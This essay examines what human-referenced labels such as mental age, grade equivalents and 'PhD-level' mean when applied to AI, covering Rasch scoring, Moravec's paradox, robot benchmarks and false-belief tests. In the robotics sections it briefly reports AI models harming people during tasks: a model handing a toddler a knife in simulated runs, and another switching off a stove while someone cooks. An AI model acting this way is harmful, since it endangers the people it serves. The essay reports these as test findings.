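# Human-referenced scales for AI capability: what "as smart as a child", "grade level" and "PhD-level" mean for machines

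## What age, grade and expertise labels mean for people, and what they assume

Developers, journalists and regulators often describe an AI system by the people it seems to match. They say a program has the verbal ability of a four-year-old, can do eighth-grade science, or has "PhD-level" reasoning. Under some safety policies, the test is whether a model could let a novice do what now takes an expert. These are human-referenced scales, whose levels stand for what some group of people can do. They are appealing because nearly everyone has met an eighth-grader, while hardly anyone knows what a score of 71% on a particular benchmark means.

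These scales come from schools and psychology clinics, where people have used them to assess other people for more than a century and have argued about them for nearly as long. A label like "reads at the level of a seven-year-old" describes a test result, but people also use it to predict abilities that the test didn't measure. For example, they might expect the child to follow a picture book but not a newspaper editorial. Such predictions are often accurate for people, because human skills tend to develop in a common order, and people who are good at one tend to be good at others. A machine's skills may not follow either pattern, and the way testers compute the labels makes it easy to miss when they don't.

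### From a raw score to an age or a grade

A raw score is a count of right answers, and on its own it means very little. Cermak (1989), in *Norms and Scores*, starts from a 14-month-old who passes 97 items on the mental half of an infant test and 44 on the motor half. The gap looks alarming until one learns that the mental half simply has more items. To make such numbers readable, a publisher gives the test to a norm group, a sample of people whose results give the scores their meaning, and reports where each new test-taker falls among them. (A criterion-referenced score does without the norm group: it lists which tasks the person managed.)

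An age equivalent is the age at which the typical member of the norm group earns a given raw score. If ten-year-olds average 17 correct drawings on a copying test and Michael gets 17, his age equivalent is ten, whatever his actual age. Grade equivalents use school grade and month instead, so 4.6 means the sixth month of fourth grade. Publishers can seldom afford to test children in every month of every grade. According to Cermak, they usually test at a few grades, draw a line through the typical scores, and use the line to estimate scores for the remaining months, sometimes well beyond the last grade they tested.

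Suppose a publisher gives a 40-item test of fourth-grade arithmetic to pupils in the second month of grades four, five, six and seven, and their typical scores are 24, 29, 33 and 36. A score of 31 is halfway between 29 and 33, so it converts to a grade equivalent of 5.7, even though the publisher tested nobody in the seventh month of fifth grade. A fourth-grader who gets 36 answers right receives a grade equivalent of 7.2.

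The girl's 7.2 means that she scored as well on fourth-grade arithmetic as a typical seventh-grader would. The usual misreading is that she is ready for seventh-grade mathematics. The test had no ratios or negative numbers, so her score doesn't show whether she can do either. She knows fourth-grade work very thoroughly but may not know anything beyond it. Cermak makes the same point about a sixth-grader with a reading grade of 9.5, who never took a ninth-grade reading test. If the publisher had stopped testing at grade five, the 7.2 would be extrapolated from the scores of younger students, and no seventh-grader would have taken the test.

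The units are also uneven. On one vocabulary test in Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents*, going from 50 to 55 right answers raises the age equivalent by four months, from 4 years 0 months to 4 years 4 months, while going from 165 to 170 raises it by nearly two years, from 16 years 4 months to 18 years 2 months. Pearson therefore warns against adding, subtracting or averaging such scores. Some test publishers don't provide age or grade equivalents at all. In *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, Plante and Anderson explain that their language test omits them because scores at neighbouring ages overlap so much. On some clinical tests, one or two raw points can move a child by half a year to a year or more, and by seventh or eighth grade the ordinary range of pupils runs from about grade 5 to grade 10.

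Age equivalents can also mislead when a skill stops developing early. In Cermak's example, some kinds of touch perception mature between six and eight, so a normal 16-year-old can receive an age equivalent of eight. The same caution applies whenever someone assigns a child's age to an adult, or a program, based on a single ability.

Expertise labels are looser than age or grade labels. No publisher keeps a table of the raw scores that PhD holders typically earn at each stage of their training. A doctorate certifies that someone finished a long course of work in one field. People infer other abilities, such as reading a paper critically, noticing a broken instrument or writing up a result, from knowing how such training usually goes. "Novice" and "expert" don't require a certificate. When someone applies these words to a machine, there is often no norm group, or only a small one that the speaker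 hasn't described.

### Mental age

The oldest of these labels is mental age. The French psychologist Alfred Binet, with Théodore Simon, published a test for schoolchildren in 1905, and they later revised it to group the tasks by the age at which children can usually do them. A child who does what the typical eight-year-old does has a mental age of eight. Because a one-year lag matters more at four than at ten, the German psychologist William Stern proposed in 1912 dividing mental age by actual age. Lewis Terman then multiplied Stern's quotient by 100 to get the original IQ. An eight-year-old with a mental age of ten scores 10/8 × 100, or 125.

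In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), the Chicago psychologist Thurstone called the whole idea a failure. He had noticed that testers were using two definitions without distinguishing them. Under the usual one, the mental age for a score is the age at which that score is the average. Under the other, it is the average age of the people who earn that score. The two agree at every score only if age and score correlate perfectly. In a sample of children who average eight years old, with a correlation of 0.8 between age and score and straight-line relations between them, many younger and older children also earn the ten-year-olds' average score. The average age of everyone who earns it is 8 + 0.8² × 2, or about 9.3. The same score therefore gives a mental age of 10 under the first definition and about 9.3 under the second.

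Mental age is even more ambiguous for adults. Average scores on these tests level off somewhere around 16, so the average 40-year-old performs like the average 16-year-old, and the usual definition assigns that performance every age from 16 upwards. Defining mental age as the average age of the people who earn a score doesn't solve this, because the result depends on how many people of each age the tester recruited. Thurstone wanted to replace mental age and IQ with a percentile among people of the same age. This works well for people but less well for a machine, which has no age-mates. Anyone reporting a percentile for a model must first choose a human comparison group, and the percentile depends on that choice.

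In *Penry v. Lynaugh* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a person's mental age should rule out execution. A Texas jury had sentenced Johnny Paul Penry to death for a murder he committed at 22. A psychologist had measured his IQ at 54 and put his mental age at six and a half, but his social maturity at nine or ten. His lawyers asked the Court to bar the execution of anyone with a mental age of seven or below. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor refused, in a part of the opinion that no other justice joined. She accepted that the concept had intuitive appeal, but said it may underestimate what a disabled adult has learned from life and overestimate his use of logic and foresight. She also noted that mental age stops rising at 15 or 16, so the average 20-year-old has a mental age of 15. She worried that courts might also use mental age to deny an adult the right to marry or sign a contract.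 Justice William Brennan, who would have banned the execution of anyone with an intellectual disability, agreed that mental age was a less reliable guide than a clinical diagnosis.

The court banned executions of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002, in Atkins v. Virginia. *Intellectual disability and death penalty*, a page by the American Civil Liberties Union, attributes the reversal to the court's finding that a public consensus had formed since its earlier ruling.

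Penry performed like a six-and-a-half-year-old on one test and a nine- or ten-year-old on another, so "he is like a seven-year-old" is a poor guide to what he will do next.

### When a label predicts

An age label predicts performance on untested tasks only if two conditions hold. First, tasks must have roughly the same order of difficulty for the new test-taker as for the norm group, so that success on a hard task implies success on the easier ones. Second, someone at the eight-year-old level in one area must be near that level in others. A person could meet the first condition in every area and still have a very uneven profile (the pattern of scores across abilities), such as the vocabulary of a twelve-year-old and the arithmetic of a six-year-old. Averaging these to an age of nine would not describe either ability accurately.

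Developmental psychologists tested both conditions on people, in a long dispute over intellectual disability. Edward Zigler of Yale argued from the late 1960s that children with an intellectual disability and no known brain damage or genetic disorder develop as other children do, only more slowly and to a lower final level. His opponents thought that such children reason differently from other children of the same mental age. The dispute produced two hypotheses, either of which could be true without the other. The "similar sequence" hypothesis is that all children pass through the same stages in the same order. The "similar structure" hypothesis is that children with the same mental age reason alike, whatever their IQ.

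*Cognitive Development in Retarded and Nonretarded Persons* (Weisz and Zigler, 1979; the title uses the clinical term of its day) reviewed 31 studies of the sequence hypothesis. The tasks came from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who described childhood as a fixed series of stages. One study covered 65 institutionalised children and adolescents with such profound disabilities that none reached the level of a two-year-old on a standard test. When the 11 tasks were ranked by how many children passed them, they followed Piaget's order, except that 53 children passed one task and only 49 passed the task that should have come before it. With that doubtful easier task removed, 59 of the 65 children passed every task below their own highest stage.

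Another study looked at conservation, the understanding that a lump of clay keeps its amount, weight and volume when it changes shape. Among 159 people aged from about 7 to 52, everyone who understood conservation of weight also understood it for amount, and everyone who understood it for volume understood it for both weight and amount. Weisz and Zigler found the same order in nearly all the evidence they reviewed, with a possible exception for people with marked abnormalities in their brain-wave recordings. The studies varied a good deal in quality, and the review left out reading and language. Ten years later, Cermak warned in writing about scales built on such sequences that children's actual development is often less regular than the theory. Still, the ordering condition held up well for Piaget's tasks in a very mixed population.

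Evidence on similar structure is more divided. In *Cognitive Development in Retarded and Nonretarded Persons*, Weisz and Yeates (1981) collected 104 comparisons between groups with and without a disability but with the same mental age. The groups did not reliably differ in 72% of the comparisons. The group without a disability did better in 24% and worse in 4%. Most of the differences came from studies that hadn't screened out people with organic impairments such as brain injury or Down's syndrome. Only three of the 33 comparisons that did screen them out showed a gap. Weisz and Yeates conceded that a finding of "no difference" can mean the samples were too small to show one.

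That result did not carry over to learning and other cognitive tasks outside Piaget's theory. Weiss, Weisz and Bromfield (1986), in *Performance of Retarded and Nonretarded Persons on Information-Processing Tasks*, reviewed the 24 studies out of 227 that met strict criteria and found that the groups with a disability did significantly worse than their mental-age peers. They offered several possible explanations without settling on one. Even with mental age carefully matched and organic impairment screened out, the label predicted people's performance on Piagetian tasks but overpredicted it on these others, so it would be odd to assume that it predicts a neural network's performance any better.

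### One score, two patterns

A common way to turn right answers into an ability estimate is the Rasch model, a formula named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It gives the chance of success on an item (a single question or task) from the solver's ability θ minus the item's difficulty b:

P(success) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is one half. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. The best-fitting ability is the value of θ that makes the chances for all the items add up to the number the solver got right, so it depends on how many items the solver got right, not on which ones.

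Suppose a test has ten items, ordered from easiest to hardest for people, with difficulties spaced evenly from −2.25 to 2.25. A child passes items 1 to 6, and a machine passes items 1, 4, 6, 8, 9 and 10. Because both have six right, the Rasch model assigns them the same ability, about 0.6, and therefore the same chance of success on any given item.

| Item, easiest to hardest for people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
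|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at ability 0.6 | 95% | 91% | 86% | 79% | 70% | 59% | 46% | 34% | 24% | 16% |
| Child | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Machine | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |

If six-year-olds typically get six items right, both solvers are "six years old" on this test. Someone who knew only that label might guess that each solver passed the six easiest items and failed the other four. That guess would be right on all ten items for the child but only four for the machine (items 1, 4, 6 and 7).

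A simple misfit count detects this. It is the number of pairs of one failed item and one passed item in which the failed item was easier. The child's count is zero. The machine failed items 2, 3, 5 and 7 and passed five, five, four and three harder items respectively, which gives a count of 17. Four failures and six passes make 24 pairs, so the highest possible count is 24.

A solver whose successes were unrelated to human difficulty would have an expected count of 12. A count of 17 therefore leans towards the reverse of the human order, but ten items are too few to prove a reversal, since about 18% of random arrangements of six passes among ten items give 17 or more. Only one of the 210 possible arrangements gives a count of 0. Under the Rasch model with these difficulties, the child's pattern is also roughly 4,900 times as probable as the machine's. The total, and any age or grade computed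 from it, will look equally plausible in both cases, so only a check on the pattern, such as this misfit count, can reveal the bad label.

Testers have standard statistics for checking how well a set of answers fits the formula, and researchers have begun to compute them for language models. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) compared people's answers with model-generated ones on rating scales of computer and mobile-device skills. One of its fit statistics, infit, should be near 1, and low values mean the answers are more regular than the formula predicts. Infit fell below 0.70 for 38% of the human records and 43% of the model records on the computer scale, and for 37% and 53% on the mobile scale. The scales have no right answers, so these figures don't measure ability. But they show that many people also fit the formula badly, so a machine's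 misfit should be compared with people's.

### Human tests given to models

Three American associations of researchers and testers issued the current edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the field's professional rulebook, in 2014. The *Standards* defines validity as the degree to which theory and evidence support a particular interpretation of a test score for a particular purpose, so a test is never valid in general. "This girl has mastered fourth-grade arithmetic" and "this girl is ready for seventh grade" are two interpretations of the same score, and each needs its own evidence. "This model reasons like a seventh-grader" would be another interpretation, and it would need evidence from models.

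*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that first appeared in 2025, argues that nobody has supplied that evidence. It compares using human tests on AI to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The display may show a number, but if it showed zero, no one would conclude that the robot had died. The paper identifies a population mismatch, because test-makers choose and weight items using the answers of a particular population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and a language model doesn't belong to it. It also identifies a construct mismatch, because traits such as extraversion and intelligence are abstractions from the behaviour of embodied, social creatures, and they may not be the right abstractions for a model even if the item statistics agreed.

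They ask for measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same level of the trait should have the same distribution of answers in every group. The ten-item example looks like a violation, because nominally equal ability comes with very different results on items 2 and 10, but establishing this would require testing many machines, not just one.

Sühr and colleagues give an example from a personality questionnaire. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, open-mindedness had a loading of 0.60 on that item, so it accounted for about 36% of the variation in the answers. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, or about 6% of the variation.

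It is doubtful that this proves much about tests of ability. A hundred runs of one model are a hundred samples from a single test-taker, so there may have been no stable differences for the trait to explain. Eighteen of the 60 items were dropped because the answers never varied. Sühr and colleagues themselves say that treating a model as a population is disputable. Their remark about averages seems more telling. Human averages lie near the middle of the 1-to-5 scale, and some items are worded in reverse, so a program that always picks the same option also lands near the middle and looks "human-like". As with the child and the machine, the totals agree for unrelated reasons.

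A test can be used to measure a model's performance on a set of tasks without treating the score as a measure of a human trait. If a model answers 90% of a set of exam questions, that result holds whatever trait the exam measures in people. Sühr and colleagues accept much of this. They cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who credits shared benchmarks with much of the progress in machine learning, and they agree that benchmarks can rank models reliably, but within limits. When researchers rebuilt well-known image test sets from scratch, the ranking of models held but the accuracy figures changed. Rankings are also stable only among models with the same training data, a condition that no comparison between a model and a person can meet. Even as a measure of task performance, a total score depends on the mix of questions. MMLU, a widely used collection of exam-style questions, has 1,763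 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law raises the simple average far more than extra training in chemistry.

Under the task-benchmark reading, a tester can therefore report "solved 36 of these 40 fourth-grade problems" but not the 7.2 label. That is a real loss for anyone who wanted the label for prediction, such as employers, who rely on exam results and job skill going together in people, or researchers trying to calibrate AI scales on the whole world's population. But the position paper's title goes further than its argument, which is only against treating a model's score as a measure of a human trait without new evidence. Some of that evidence is not hard to gather. A tester with item-by-item results from people and a range of models can check whether the same items are hard for both, and whether a model that does well in one area does well in the others.

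## Moravec's paradox: do machines acquire skills in the reverse of the human order?

The best-known rule about which tasks are hard for machines is that the order of difficulty is the reverse of the human one. The roboticist Hans Moravec stated it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

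Others had noticed the pattern before him. Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, described it in 1983 as a myth that had grown up in the field (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Moravec's paradox*). Marvin Minsky wrote in 1986 that people are least aware of what their minds do best. Rodney Brooks, who began building robots around sensing and action in the 1980s, later said that early researchers had equated intelligence with what highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess and calculus, and not with things a four-year-old does effortlessly, such as telling a cup from a chair.

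Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has had that long to improve how they do it. People don't notice how much processing these skills require, so they feel easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and published 707 digits in 1873, but his calculation was wrong after the 527th digit. In 1989 a computer produced over a billion digits in a few months. On this view, how hard people find a task is weak evidence of how hard it is to build a machine that does it.

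If Moravec was right, no single human age can describe a machine's abilities, because a program could play checkers as well as an adult but see and move worse than a one-year-old.

### Narayanan's fact check

Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, argues that the rule is neither true nor useful. A proper test, he says, would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. According to Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, nobody has done this, and the trouble starts with choosing the tasks. His examples fill a two-by-two table:

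| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is; choosing moves in tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Identifying hit songs; predicting stock prices; reading undeciphered scripts |

AI researchers have little reason to discuss the top-left cell, because programmers solve such tasks every day, or the bottom-right cell, because hardly anyone makes progress there. They are interested in soccer because people show that it can be done, and in web search because it is so useful. Anyone who looks only at the soccer and web search cells will see a strong negative relation between how hard tasks are for humans and how hard they are for machines, whatever the relation is across all tasks.

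Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell, so that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Researchers discuss every task in the soccer and web-search cells but only one in ten of the others. Among the 220 tasks they discuss, the correlation is −0.82. If the true correlation were instead +0.5, with 150 tasks in each neglected cell and 50 in each of the others, the same selection would still produce a correlation of −0.54 among the discussed tasks.

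This undermines the usual evidence for the paradox, but it doesn't show that the paradox is false. Narayanan hasn't drawn a representative sample either, and it is hard to say what one would look like, since nobody has a list of all tasks. The problem is smaller for age labels, which concern only skills that people learn at some age. Moravec's sentence was also narrower than the rule people later drew from it. He compared test-taking and checkers with perception and movement, and the comparison seems roughly right for the computers of 1988.

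Much of perception has since stopped being hard. Around 2012, neural networks running on graphics processors became dramatically better at recognising objects in pictures. Narayanan notes that the main scientific ideas behind them dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, and that the hardware came later. Recognising objects is a very old skill, so by Moravec's reasoning it should have been among the last to fall. (It is only one part of seeing, and benchmarks such as BabyVision compare models with young children on other parts.)

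Narayanan also guesses at the flaw in the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may build on what animal brains learned long before. If so, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a computer to acquire.

### Reasoning in closed and open domains

Moravec's idea of machine reasoning came from programs like STRIPS, a 1970s planner that could work out how to stack blocks. Narayanan objects that such programs succeed only in narrow domains with fully specified rules, like chess. Elsewhere they need common sense, which believers in the paradox themselves list as hard for AI, so it was never true in general that reasoning is easy for machines.

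He suggests that a lack of feedback and knowledge may limit reasoning in both people and machines. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but nobody can give instant, accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Similarly, a medical program can't use reasoning to make up for facts that medicine hasn't yet discovered.

In January 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI reasoning able to replace experts in open-ended domains, such as law or scientific research, was still very much unsolved. He also said that much of his work rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth. In mathematics, both claims are now out of date, because AI systems settled famous open problems during 2026. Research mathematics requires the solver to find ideas as well as apply rules, so it is not narrow in the way chess is. But a computer can check a finished proof, so the results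 fit his suggestion about feedback rather well. We can't infer much from them about law, where no such check exists.

His warning about brittleness in everyday settings has held up better. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in a real home. But the results show that a model can respond correctly to a written description of a scene and still fail to recognise the same scene through a camera.

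### Robots at the end of 2026

Moving around and handling things have turned out to be very different problems for robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a February 2026 review for the research institute Epoch AI, found that companies were already selling autonomous navigation, while most household tasks remained in the laboratory. Wheeled robots had been delivering restaurant food in parts of Japan for nearly two years, and a humanoid had walked through snow at −47°C for several hours. Robots have since outrun Usain Bolt, as *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) mentions in passing. Firm success rates for navigation are scarce, so Rivière and Denain mostly infer reliability from customers' continued use of the machines.

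They explain the gap by how much error each task allows. A robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. This seems a better explanation than evolutionary age. Animals moved about long before any had hands, so by Moravec's argument, walking should be harder to engineer than grasping.

Some movements are still difficult for machines with legs, however. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) describes simulated tests in which general-purpose AI models had to find a seat and sit on it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon found the seat in seven of eight episodes, and in seven it came within 20 centimetres and issued a command to sit. Neither it nor any other model in the comparison managed to sit down.

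Robots handle objects best when the objects and the surroundings stay the same. The French startup Gobano says its robot folded white towels in an industrial laundry for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace, according to DeGeurin. In *RxBrain* (2026), after training on real-robot data, a real robot set a table in 97 of 100 trials, folded and stored glasses in 95, and picked up trash in 68. Robots do much worse at precise work with small parts. In the *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), a robot unscrewed a cap in four of ten attempts and never fully inserted a screw.

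Homes are harder because each one is different. In September 2026 the company Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that its robots had never entered. The robots completed 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version without pretraining on recordings of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Figure had trained the robots on the same chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. The robots completed 67% of trials for making beds and 40% for tidying toys (Hart, 2026, *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*).

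Picking up toys is surely the easier chore for a person, but the scoring explains at least part of the reversal. A tidying trial counted as a success only if the robot put away all 13 to 15 toys without any safety intervention by a human, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. If each toy were an independent attempt, a success rate of about 94% per toy would produce 40% for the whole room. Giving credit for each toy could easily have made tidying look like the easier task.

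The startup Sunday has reported better results on laundry alone. In July it claimed a success rate above 99% for folding clothes in unfamiliar homes (IT之家, *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%*, 2026). 周 (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* that Sunday's robot Memo then did 121 folding jobs in 20 new homes that autumn, handling 1,860 garments, and ran without remote control for 99.8% of the working time. The last figure measures autonomy, not how many garments were folded properly.

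A model that only decides what a household robot should do can still perform worse when the house changes. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested Google's Gemma model on 174 task-home combinations across ten simulated homes. Gemma succeeded in 42.0% of the combinations, compared with the 60.3% predicted from its results on the same tasks in the main test house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking, which it had never done in the main house. People who use age labels rarely think about this kind of failure, because a child who can set the table at home can usually set it at a neighbour's.

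### A different order is enough

Age labels make sense only if machines acquire skills in roughly the same order as humans. Narayanan's objections, even if they are all correct, undermine only the claim that machines acquire them in the reverse order, and there are many possible orders in between.

If machines acquired skills in exactly the reverse of the human order, their results would be easier to predict than if the two orders were unrelated. Suppose a machine gets six items right on a ten-item test. If its order is the reverse of the human one, it passes the six hardest items. Someone who guesses from the label that it passed the six easiest will be right about two of the ten items, while someone who knows about the reversal will be right about all ten. If the machine's order is unrelated to the human one, either guess will be right about five items on average, and knowing how people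 do on the test doesn't help.

Two machines can also have different orders from each other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, let OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot on the 42 tasks of a benchmark called RoboDojo, with 50 attempts at each and no robot-specific training for the evaluation. Astra's average success rate was higher than that of all 40 specialised robot programs on the public leaderboard. The best of those, DM0.5, came close behind it, with a very different profile:

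| Task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard average | 22.5% | 19.3% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks by language | 40% | 2.7% |
| Insert tubes | 0% | 59.3% |

On the equation and tube tasks, Astra seems to fit Moravec's paradox, while DM0.5 resembles a small child. A third program, GalaxeaVLA, built a tower in 78.7% of its attempts. Astra succeeded in 2%, and in one failed attempt it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block. Choosing moves in tic-tac-toe takes very little reasoning, but the game can be hard for an AI that has to move the pieces itself. Astra never completed the tic-tac-toe task, while another robot program succeeded 58.7% of the time.

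Zhang and colleagues chose these tasks because the scores were far apart, so the table can't show how the two orders compare across all 42. Astra also received written task descriptions that the other programs did not. But other studies also found that it was weak with physical detail. In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026), Zhou, Hou and colleagues measured 40% success on real robots, where Astra was reliable at simple pick-and-place, and 11.1% on simulated tasks that required exact alignment and rotation. A pilot study in *VICTR* (2026) likewise found that Astra planned well and that physical execution was the bottleneck.

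Converting any of these percentages into an age would first require testing children with the same blocks, time limit and pass mark.

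## Verbal IQ and false-belief tests: programs scored as children

The Wechsler Preschool and Primary Scale of Intelligence, an IQ test for children aged about four to seven, comes with tables for comparing a child's answers with those of children the same age whom the publisher has tested. Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, gave the verbal part of the test's third edition to ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts from MIT. ConceptNet scored 100, which is average for a four-year-old. The team had announced the result in 2013 under the title "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System", but in the 2015 paper they warned readers not to interpret it that way.

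### An IQ for ConceptNet

ConceptNet stores statements from web users as pairs of concepts joined by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn is a deer". Companion software, AnalogySpace, puts about 22,000 of the concepts into a table and compresses it so that similar concepts have similar entries. Because ConceptNet can't hold a conversation, the researchers wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to put the test questions into a form the system could use.

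The real test questions are confidential, so the researchers made up the published examples, such as "Why do we put on sunscreen in summer?" Their code identified this as a why-question and removed the "why". ConceptNet's language tools then turned the rest into four concepts: "put", "sunscreen", "put sunscreen" and "summer". The researchers' code dropped "put" and "sunscreen", because "put sunscreen" already contained them. AnalogySpace then searched seven relations that could answer a why-question, such as "causes" and "used for", and returned "used for box" as the best match. The system did better on "Why do we shower?" ("become clean"), but when asked where food goes after you swallow it, it answered "refrigerator". It also answered "blue" to almost every question about colour until the researchers wrote a special routine, so the IQ score partly reflects their code.

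Stellan Ohlsson, the team's psychologist, graded the answers with the publisher's guide. The team then had to choose an age for ConceptNet, because the tables convert the same number of points into different scores at different ages. Its verbal IQ was 100 as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. (A modern IQ is no longer mental age divided by actual age. It places a child among others of the same age, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Under the old formula, a mental age of four would mean an IQ of 80 at five and 57 at seven.)

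The average of 100 conceals large differences between subtests. On each one, the average four-year-old scores 10, with a standard deviation of 3:

| Subtest | What the child has to do | ConceptNet's score at age four |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Say what a word means | 13 |
| Similarities | Say what two things have in common | 13 |
| Information | State an everyday fact | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | Name something from up to three clues | 7 |
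| Comprehension | Explain why people do something | 7 |

A verbal IQ needs only three of the five subtests, and the examiner may choose them as long as at least two come from Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning. On those three, ConceptNet scored at the 50th percentile of four-year-olds. Its score rose to the 79th percentile with the best permitted set and fell to the 21st with the worst. The 21st percentile is an IQ of about 88, so choosing the worst set lowers the score as much as comparing ConceptNet with children a year older.

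Similarities was no harder than Vocabulary or Information, perhaps because AnalogySpace was designed to group concepts. The researchers had expected it to be harder because it requires comparing two definitions as well as finding them. An earlier release with slightly fewer concepts had scored 19 on Similarities, three standard deviations above the average four-year-old.

The test also orders its questions by how hard children find them. The examiner ends a subtest after a run of failures, such as five in a row, because a child who fails those is unlikely to pass the harder questions that follow. A program might well pass some of those later questions. ConceptNet earned only two points on Comprehension and three on Word Reasoning, and the published scores don't show whether it would have earned more without the stopping rule.

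Some real four-year-olds have profiles this uneven, so ConceptNet's wrong answers are better evidence against the label. In one made-up Word Reasoning question, the clues were that the animal has a mane if it is male, lives in Africa, and is a big yellowish-brown cat. ConceptNet's top answer was "dog", followed by "farm", "creature", "home" and "cat". A four-year-old may not know the word "lion", but would be unlikely to suggest a farm. Ohlsson and colleagues concluded that the results do not show that ConceptNet has a four-year-old's verbal abilities. They recommended children's IQ tests only for comparing AI systems with each other.

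### One model, three ages

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want or intend, and to use this to predict their behaviour. Psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks. In an "unexpected transfer" story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. Where will John look for it? In an "unexpected contents" story, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". What does she think is inside? Children can usually answer these questions from about the age of four.

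In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 of these tasks to a series of OpenAI language models. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40%, like children of three and a half. GPT-3.5 (davinci-003) solved 90%, like seven-year-olds, and GPT-4 solved 95%.

A program could pass a false-belief task by assuming that the character is always wrong. Kosinski therefore rewrote the tasks and added control stories in which the character's belief is true, for example because Sam looks into the bag. The revised paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (PNAS, 2024), gave a model credit for a task only if it answered 16 questions correctly across eight versions of a story. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, which Kosinski matched to the performance of six-year-olds. GPT-3.5 fell to 60% with the rewritten tasks and to 20% with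 the controls, below the average three-year-old.

Kosinski's first draft had put GPT-3.5 at the level of nine-year-olds. Within a year, the same model had been scored at the level of a nine-year-old, a seven-year-old and a child under three. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still lists it at nine.

GPT-4's age of six is also uncertain because no six-year-old took Kosinski's test. The figure for children comes from a meta-analysis of 178 earlier studies, and Kosinski notes that such studies usually score more leniently. Each of his tasks requires 16 correct answers. Someone with a 95% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, would solve only 44% of the tasks, and solving 75% would take a 98% chance on each question. Six-year-olds might do much worse on his test than in the earlier studies, in which case GPT-4's equivalent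 age should be higher.

GPT-4 solved 90% of the unexpected-contents tasks but only 60% of the unexpected-transfer tasks. Kosinski nevertheless thinks one ability underlies both, because the two scores had a correlation of 0.98 across the 11 models. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the models solved no tasks of either kind, and a few much stronger models are enough to produce a high correlation.

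### Small changes to the stories

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) replied to Kosinski's first draft by changing details that should make the stories easy. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 put the probability that Sam believed it held chocolate at 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the cat story, the model put the probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket at 99%, even though he had moved the cat himself. Ullman also found that an accidental double space in one prompt could change the answer.

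Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a program answers 100 small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should say it has 99% mastered multiplication, because it may have memorised the small ones.

Kosinski objects that Ullman altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few hand-picked failures can't show how often a model fails. The objection is fair, but Kosinski's own controls do measure this. GPT-3.5 failed 80% of the tasks once they included true-belief controls, so Ullman was right about that model, though GPT-4's score fell much less.

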